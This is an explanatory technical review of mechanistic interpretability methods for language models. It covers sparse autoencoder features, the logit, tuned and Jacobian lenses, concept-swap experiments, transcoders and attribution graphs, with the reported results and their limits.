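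Most people see only the highest and lowest weights. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists the ten tokens at each end. For one layer-20 feature about the Arab world, the highest include " Arabic" (0.51), " Arab" (0.48) and " Saudi" (0.45). The lowest are mostly English words spelled with the old long s, such as "itſelf" (−0.64), which have no obvious connection with the topic. Neuronpedia describes another feature, at layer 7, as responding to Arabic text, but its top ten tokens are two Arabic words and fragments of program code and other languages.

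Automated labelling uses the same lists. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), the prompt for the labelling model contains texts that activate the feature, the ten tokens it boosts most and the ten it suppresses most, and the position of its layer. *VASAE* (2026) names each feature after the token whose embedding is nearest to its decoder direction, but warns that such a name is only a way to refer to the feature and does not explain it.

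Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, instead looked at the whole distribution of each feature's weights across output tokens, for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The distribution was typically a rough bell curve with a few outliers, and the high outliers were often related. For example, one feature's top tokens were all about statistics, while its lowest tokens made no sense as a group. Other features had lopsided or heavy-tailed distributions, and three statistics helped to find them. Standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread, skewness measures whether one tail is longer, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are.

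A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a feature with a weight of 1 on ten tokens and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of about 5,000 and a standard deviation of only 0.014. A feature that raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Bloom and Lin described four kinds of feature, adapting categories that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had proposed for neurons:

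| Kind of feature | Shape of the logit weights | Typical direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | wide spread, often two humps | raises about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest, according to leading spaces and capitals |
| Prediction | long right tail | raises a class such as digits, all-capital tokens or one verb form |
| Suppression | long left tail | lowers a class of tokens |
| Local context | narrow spread, very heavy tails | raises a few tokens, such as closing brackets |

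The top ten tokens can give the wrong idea of such a feature. One appeared to promote two-letter capitalised tokens, but the full distribution showed that it raised all-capital tokens in general. To test whether a feature promotes a particular set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing", Bloom and Lin borrowed a method from genetics. They chose the set in advance, ranked all tokens by logit weight and checked whether the set was concentrated near the top. The feature that best matched the "-ing" verbs did not promote "Viking", "Ring" or "String", which the part-of-speech software had wrongly labelled as verbs. The method can test only sets that someone has thought of. A feature that scored well for boys' names turned out to have more to do with gender, since it also raised "Mr" and lowered words related to women. Bloom and Lin studied one layer in detail and did not count how many features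 of each kind there were.

Newer evidence supports using kurtosis in this way, although it comes from neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that earlier research had tied to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, which makes it more informative about learning than the description scores that were about equally high for trained and random networks.

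Tokens are also an imperfect unit for describing a feature's effect. The word "bug" has one row in the unembedding for both insects and software faults, so a high logit weight for "bug" could refer to either meaning. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding. After a prompt about a programmer who had reproduced a crash and "filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features of the two rows contributed 20.43 to this difference, and the error term contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features for software defects. In most cases the features matched the logit difference less closely. Over about 8,000 logit differences in six models, the median error was 10%, and the features alone favoured the wrong token 7% of the time.

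### How many features have a recognisable set of tokens?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted the features whose logit weights single out a coherent group of tokens. They used three measures:

- how similar the top ten tokens are in spelling
- how similar the model's embeddings of those ten tokens are
- how concentrated the weights are among the top hundred tokens, measured by entropy

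A feature had to pass on all three. One feature that passed, in Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer.

The difference in the early layers probably comes from the embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an early feature that detects a token in the input also has a high logit weight for that token. Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices for the two steps, and its early features align with the embedding matrix but not the unembedding matrix. A high pass rate in Gemma's early layers is therefore not evidence that those layers already determine the next token.

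The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off Liu and Deng chose. The measures have no natural cut-off, so they used the median at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. With the 25th percentile, 50% of Gemma-2-9B's features would pass, and with the 75th, only 10%. The pattern over depth hardly changed. The spelling test also favours features that raise variants of one word. A partition feature that raises every token without a leading space has a clear effect on the output, but its top ten tokens need not resemble each other.

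To test whether the weights predict a feature's effect when the model runs, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 passing features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the text on which each feature was most active and recorded the change in the logit of its top token. As a control for each one, they ablated a feature that had failed all three measures, was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of about the same length. Depending on the layer, the passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. Ablating the passing feature also changed the whole output distribution more, with a median KL divergence of 0.016 to 0.38 nats, against at most 0.005 for the control.

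These differences are large, but the comparison was uneven. Liu and Deng tested each passing feature at its peak activation, and they matched the control on the length of its decoder direction but not on activation strength. Ablating a feature removes its activation strength times its decoder direction, so the control may have had a smaller effect because it was less active. They also reported the size of each change without its sign, so their results don't show how often the top token's logit fell, as the logit weights predict. The test does show that the logit weights identify tokens on which a feature has a substantial effect, even when many layers follow.

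### Features without one

A feature that fails these tests may instead affect computation inside the model, for example by changing attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of the positions visible from there. The more closely a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that key's position. A feature can change a position's query, which affects where the head copies information from, or its key, which affects how much attention the position receives, even if the feature's direction doesn't point towards any particular token.

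Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to find features that should concentrate a head's attention on a few keys. By their main threshold, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B could do this in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating these features changed the head's attention pattern by a median of 0.010 to 0.246 nats, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.002 for controls (with the same weakness in the matching). Many features with a coherent set of tokens also influence attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

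Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found other roles among features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others lie along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and they affect how spread out the output probabilities are. Near the output, some raise or lower tokens according to their first letter. For one of these features, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R.

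In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues also found features whose meaning seems to change with the text. A feature might be active on facts about a casino in one article and on healthcare in another. Steering with the feature moved the continuation towards the topic it had been active on in that article. An AI judge compared the continuations with passages on which the feature had been active. For the eleven pairs of features that steered best, the judge couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The logit weights of such a feature are the same in both articles, so they can't show which topic it will promote.

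## What do lenses show when they translate activations into tokens?

A feature's logit weights are the same in every text, so they can't show how a particular activation will affect the output. To find out, researchers often use a lens, a map that turns the activation at one layer and position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of what the model is computing at that layer. The reliability of this interpretation depends on how the lens was built, and the three best-known lenses can give different tokens for the same activation.

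### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It sends an intermediate activation straight to the model's output stage:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

The logit lens needs no training. The final activation is hₗ, the activation at layer l, plus everything the later layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

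*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the lens to a small 34-layer Gemma 3 model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens were tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The model applies a softmax over the vocabulary only once, after the last layer, so the probabilities a lens computes at earlier layers are not the model's own. Suppose the lens gives tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 1 and 0 at a middle layer, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the later layers then add −3, 1 and 0 (with the normalisation held fixed), the final logits are 1, 2 and 0, and B is the most likely token at 0.665. The lens gave A 0.94 because the activation had a large component along A's row of the unembedding,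 and the later layers may remove such a component every time. The layer-by-layer probabilities in Nguyen's IG-Lens come from the same calculation, so the same caution applies to them.

The logit lens also relies on every layer representing a concept along the same direction as the final layer. Later layers can convert information from one direction to another, and the lens misses anything they have yet to convert, so it works best near the output.

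### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023. Their tuned lens first passes the activation through a matrix Aₗ and adds a vector bₗ, both specific to the layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimize the KL divergence between the result and the model's final output distribution. The tuned lens therefore predicts that distribution. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three lenses and finds the tuned lens the most accurate at every depth.

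A lens that predicts the model's output well can hide what the activation contains. One prompt in that comparison had the answer "red", which the model could reach only by working out that the question was about Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before that. An activation can contain clues to the answer before the model has computed it, and training rewards the tuned lens for using those clues.

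In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the added vector bₗ. The matrix hardly changed the activation, and without bₗ the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. Since bₗ is the same for every input, the improvement there gives no information about the text the model is reading.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 the same Anthropic researchers, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final activation, at position t′, per tiny change in one coordinate of the activation at layer l and position t. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every starting position t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

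Jₗ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Multiplying W_U by Jₗ gives one lens vector per token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the activation.

Averaging over later positions makes the lens sensitive to words that may appear after the next token. After "Marie Curie", the next token may well be "was", but an activation that encodes her profession could still make "physics" more likely ten words later. The Jacobians for those later positions capture this effect. Averaging over texts keeps directions that raise "physics" in many texts and mostly removes those that raise it in only one unusual text. A high score therefore means that the activation lies along directions that tend to make the model produce the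 token at some point.

If the softmax at the end of the lens gives "spider" 0.3, that is neither the probability that the next token is "spider" nor the probability that the model will ever write it. The lens averages effects on the next token together with effects on much later ones. It also multiplies a matrix of slopes by the whole activation, which may not give the function's value. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18, but f(3) is 9.

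Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens matched the next-token distribution worst of the three lenses. Its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because they wanted to find the concepts used in a computation, not its result.

| Lens | What enters the output stage | How researchers obtain the map | What a high score suggests |
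|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | hₗ | no fitting | the model would predict the token if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned | Aₗhₗ + bₗ | training to match the output distribution | the model will probably predict the token next |
| Jacobian | Jₗhₗ | averaging slopes over many texts | the activation tends to make the token likelier, now or later |

### Unspoken concepts in the middle layers

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the Jacobian lens produced noise. It almost never named the token that the model went on to predict, and its scores had the kurtosis of a bell curve, with no small group of tokens standing out. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the lens produced recognisable concepts, and in the last few layers its readings shifted to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know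 whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

In one test, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". The model's output distribution showed neither the fruit nor the arithmetic, since the sentence it was copying practically settled the next token.

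To compare the lenses more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. On all six sets, the Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and large for tasks such as multilingual prompts and order of operations. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost none of the concepts on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

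### Swapping one concept for another

A word in a lens reading may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for, say, "spider" and "ant". The activation's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which also works when the vectors aren't at right angles. If σ exchanges the two coordinates, the new activation is

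h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Any part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same, and the later layers run on the result.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After the swap at all token positions, it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the answer implied by the new concept became the most likely token 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

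The lens vector for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers at different depths. If this explained the result, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

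The method is less reliable when the same swap is used for many questions. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, a swap at normal strength produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and a double-strength swap did so in 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 country trials and in none of the 48 trials with number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them doesn't line up with the lens vectors for the number tokens.

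Another experiment shows that the same concept can matter for one prediction and not for another. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, they asked it for a famous author in the passage's language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens readings about equally often for both kinds of task, so a researcher can't conclude from a lens reading alone that the concept influences the next-token distribution in that text.

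### The J-space and what lies outside it

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so together they can rebuild practically any activation. To ask how much of an activation the lens accounts for, Gurnee and colleagues allowed only a few vectors at a time:

h ≈ Σₜ cₜvₜ, with every cₜ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Here vₜ is the lens vector for token t. The J-space is the set of all vectors of this form, usually with k no higher than 25. That limit was chosen by adding lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would, which typically happened after about 25 vectors in the middle layers. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

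That small part has a large influence on multi-step reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. About 10–15% of each direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping only this part changed the answer to the intended one on 61% of the questions. Swapping the rest, which held the other 85–90% of the variance, did so on 28%, and on 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

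They used an SAE to examine what the remainder contains. Passing a feature's decoder direction through the lens gives a score for every token, much like the feature's logit weights but with the average effect of the later layers included. After excluding features that fire just before the model writes one of the feature's own top tokens, they found that the share of features pointing towards a few tokens, by their kurtosis cut-off, peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. One of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", and its top lens tokens were forms of the word "limit", even though the model wasn't about to write "limit" there.

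Most features lie outside the J-space by this measure. Examples include features for the loop variable in a countdown, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in papers. Their top lens tokens are unrelated to what activates them. Researchers who rely on lens readings would overlook these features, although a model needs the information they carry to continue code or a citation correctly.

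An ablation experiment also suggests that much of the ordinary output distribution comes from elsewhere. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along its ten strongest lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. The widest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

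### An outside review and a failed replication

Anthropic invited an outside interpretability researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer's group fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts instead of 1,000, and reproduced several of the experiments. The reviewer found the swaps on multi-step questions especially convincing. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. That would also happen if the model had a general direction, such as one for France, that led to both "France" and "Paris" without a separate second step. The depth comparison is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen results don't rule it out in Qwen.

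The reviewer also argued that most of the Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from including future tokens. A version restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues describe their versions of the lens as fairly consistent. If the reviewer is right, the lens succeeds mainly because it isn't limited to the next token, and less because it corrects for directions that change between layers.

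The reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to produce both misses and false positives, because it has no vector for a concept without a single-token name and averaging over texts adds noise. Gurnee and colleagues report similar problems. "Blackmail" appears only as its first fragment, "black", and at some positions they could not interpret the top tokens. They built an extension with vectors for about 12,700 words, including multi-token words, but it sometimes gave the answer early, as the tuned lens does. The reviewer recommends using the Jacobian lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and checking them by other means.

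A separate replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had a negative result. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The exception was GPT-2 Medium's first layer, where the two lenses were only one rank apart.

This result counts less against the Jacobian lens than it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found that lens to be the worst next-token predictor in Claude. The replication didn't look for known intermediate concepts or try any swaps. A second test came closer to the lens's purpose by scoring each of the next five tokens, but the logit lens did better again, by eight to nine nats at every distance in GPT-2 Small. However, a score in nats treats the softmax as a forecast for one specific position, which the Jacobian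 lens doesn't provide. The tests show that the lens is a poor choice for forecasting text in these models, but not whether models as small as GPT-2 have readable intermediate concepts at all.

The replication also exposed a weakness in ranking tests, because a lens can rank the right token fairly high just by favouring common tokens. When the replication's author set 99% of the entries of the Jacobian matrix to zero, the lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choices across all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

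### Lenses fitted on different languages

The texts used to fit a lens can change its reading of the same activation. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He et al. fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations from 80 prompts. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, after a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

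In Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64–100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. In Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80%. The English and German lenses disagreed on as many as 87% at one layer, even though the two languages share an alphabet.

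Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the middle layers while Claude answered a question in Chinese, and took this as a sign that the model partly "thinks in English". The comparison by He and colleagues undermines that inference, since a lens fitted on Chinese might have shown Chinese words. Gurnee and colleagues also supported their claim with a swap experiment. The model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", and exchanging the English lens vectors for "big" and "long" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is good evidence that the model used those directions to choose its answer, but it doesn't show that the directions are specifically English, because a direction for bigness in any language could have the same effect.

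To check whether two lenses agree beneath the level of tokens, He and colleagues used the SAE that they had trained on the rows of the unembedding. It writes the row of each token t as

wₜ = μ + Σᵢ qₜᵢdᵢ + rₜ

where μ is an average row, qₜᵢ is how strongly the row uses feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction, and rₜ is the part the SAE fails to rebuild. If a lens passes the vector h̃ to the unembedding, feature i contributes qₜᵢ(dᵢ · h̃) to the token's score. The features come from the unembedding alone, so they are the same for every lens, whatever texts it was fitted on.

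Some of the disagreement between lenses was a matter of translation. For "London" and its Chinese equivalent, the same feature contributed most to both scores. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens' scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral. In the other cases, the top contributing feature also differed.

These comparisons depend on how well the features reproduce the scores. He and colleagues counted a difference between two logits as covered if the features favoured the right token and got the size of the difference wrong by less than half. Even by this fairly loose test, the features covered only 71.6% to 81.2% of the differences across six models, though that was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best simpler method for each model.

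Results varied more when they replaced a model's entire unembedding with the rebuilt rows. The most likely token stayed the same in 90% of cases in Ministral but only 33% in Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, even though Gemma's rebuilt rows captured 83% of the variance of the originals. A smaller SAE for Gemma captured only 71% of the variance but kept the same top token in 62% of cases. As with the compressed unembeddings that Kadav and colleagues tested, a smaller average error didn't guarantee better predictions.

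### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders avoid the limit of one token per concept by describing an activation in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards a small squared reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE, and ignores the original model's output. The rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but can include false details, such as a particular king whom the text never mentions. In one test, the researchers edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They then added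 the resulting change to the model's activation, and the steering succeeded about half the time. The description evidently captured information the model used, but it doesn't give the probability of any token. Even if a description mentions rabbits repeatedly, the probability of "rabbit" as the next word may be high or low.

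## How does a feature in a middle layer reach the output?

A feature's logit weights measure only the part of its effect that goes straight to the unembedding. The rest passes through later attention heads and feed-forward networks, and can be larger than the direct part or have the opposite sign.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and a logit weight of 0.5 for "Austin", with the normalisation divisor fixed at 1. Its direct effect on that logit is +1. If the feature also activates a later neuron to a strength of 2, and that neuron's logit weight for "Austin" is w, the feature's total effect is 1 + 2w. When w is 0.5, the neuron doubles the effect to +2. When w is −0.5, the two effects cancel. When w is −1.5, the total is −2, so the feature makes "Austin" less likely despite its positive logit weight.

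Real models contain components that work against each other. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, while "negative" heads make that name less likely. Backup heads can take over when a researcher ablates the main ones, so the output may change much less than the main heads' direct contribution would suggest.

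### Measuring the total effect on one prompt

The Jacobian lens averages effects over many texts, but explaining a particular prediction requires the effect on one prompt. The exact method is ablation. Choose a number m that summarises the output, such as a logit, and run the model twice:

total effect of ablating feature i = m(run with fᵢ = 0) − m(original run)

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also used pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". On the first prompt, they gave a feature the value it had on the second, instead of setting it to zero. Their m was log P("are") − log P("is"), which equals the difference between the two logits.

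Ablation needs a separate run for every feature. With 100 active features per position, 30 layers and 20 tokens, that makes 60,000 runs for one short prompt. A cheaper method uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes as each entry of the activation changes and all later layers respond:

estimated effect = (new value − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ, where ∂m/∂fᵢ = ∇ₕm · dᵢ

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all features. If no layers follow and the divisor s is fixed, the slope for a token's logit is the feature's logit weight divided by s.

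This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same up to the new value. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(f − 3) and adds the result to a logit, and f is 4. The neuron's output is 1, so ablating the feature lowers the logit by 1. The slope at f = 4 is also 1, so the estimated drop is 4, which is too large. The estimate can also be too small when a later component has levelled off, because the slope is then zero even though removing the feature entirely might have a large effect.

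Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the old and new values. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues used, the estimated drop in the ReLU example is 0.8, close to the true drop of 1. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, they found that the simple gradient was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first feed-forward network and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were considerably more accurate.

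Even exact ablation can give misleading results. If either of two features is enough to trigger a later neuron, ablating only one has no effect, even though the model depends on the pair.

Marks and colleagues kept the features with the largest estimated effects, estimated the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

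faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

The feature circuit needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the preference, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison is biased towards the features, because some of their nodes were SAE reconstruction errors, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model's performance. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so their interpretation covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

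### Transcoders

SAEs describe activations, but they don't explain how the features at one layer produce those at the next. Between them is a feed-forward network, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the feed-forward network. It reads the network's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few active features. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature's raw score, through the residual stream, is then a simple product:

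contribution of s to t = fₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Here dₛ is the earlier feature's decoder direction and eₜ is the later feature's encoder direction (leaving out normalisation).

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. If fₖ holds the feature strengths at layer k, the predicted output at layer l is

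ŷₗ = Σ W_dec(k→l) fₖ, summed over all layers k ≤ l

Cross-layer transcoders give much shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders' graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, which the shorter graph does not show. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the cross-layer version is easier to read but less faithful.

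### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, the original model with transcoder outputs in place of its feed-forward outputs. Small errors at each layer can add up, so the replacement model's predictions often differ from the original's. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. This model holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant at their values from the original run, and adds back whatever the transcoder did not reconstruct at each layer and position. Its logits match the original's exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own activation functions.

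The attribution graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at each position, each reconstruction error, and each output token to be explained. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's strength times the sum of all linear paths from it to the target. These paths run directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its raw score, apart from constant terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace an effect back past them.

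Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total for its target. If a logit receives +3 from one feature and −1 from another, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. With A for the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

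By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output tokens, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two paths that cancel exactly can both have a high influence, even though together they have no effect. The influence score therefore measures how much a feature is involved in a prediction rather than its total effect.

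### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas or has just learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

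In the graph, features with similar roles were grouped by hand. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The "Texas" features also raise that logit directly, and the "Dallas" features connect directly to the "say Austin" features. One late feature lowers the logit of "Austin" in contexts where that token is likely to come next.

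The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also took the "California" features from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

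This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state. The evidence from the features' effects on each other is weaker, because the intervention method makes some of the direct effects in the graph almost certain to appear. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original strength instead. The answer "Sacramento" therefore shows that the two-step path can determine the output, but not how much of the probability of "Austin" came from that path rather than from the shortcuts.

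### How faithful are the graphs?

The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of Qwen3 0.6B, but on prompts from its own memory tasks. The figures come from different models and kinds of prompt, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

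The local replacement model always matches the original only because the error nodes make up the difference. Matching a model exactly on a single input is easy. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held the nonlinear parts of several models constant and reproduced the final vector with a linear map to about one part in a million, but the map failed on slightly different inputs.

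A more informative measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Tracing can work much less well on unusual text. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

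To compare the graphs with the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the KL divergence of the output distribution better than its direct edge to the logit did, so the paths through other features help predict the total effect. Influence between pairs of features also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. But when they made the same small change in the original model and the local replacement model, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew substantially over the following layers. A graph is therefore least reliable for long chains, such as those that link a feature in an early layer to the output.

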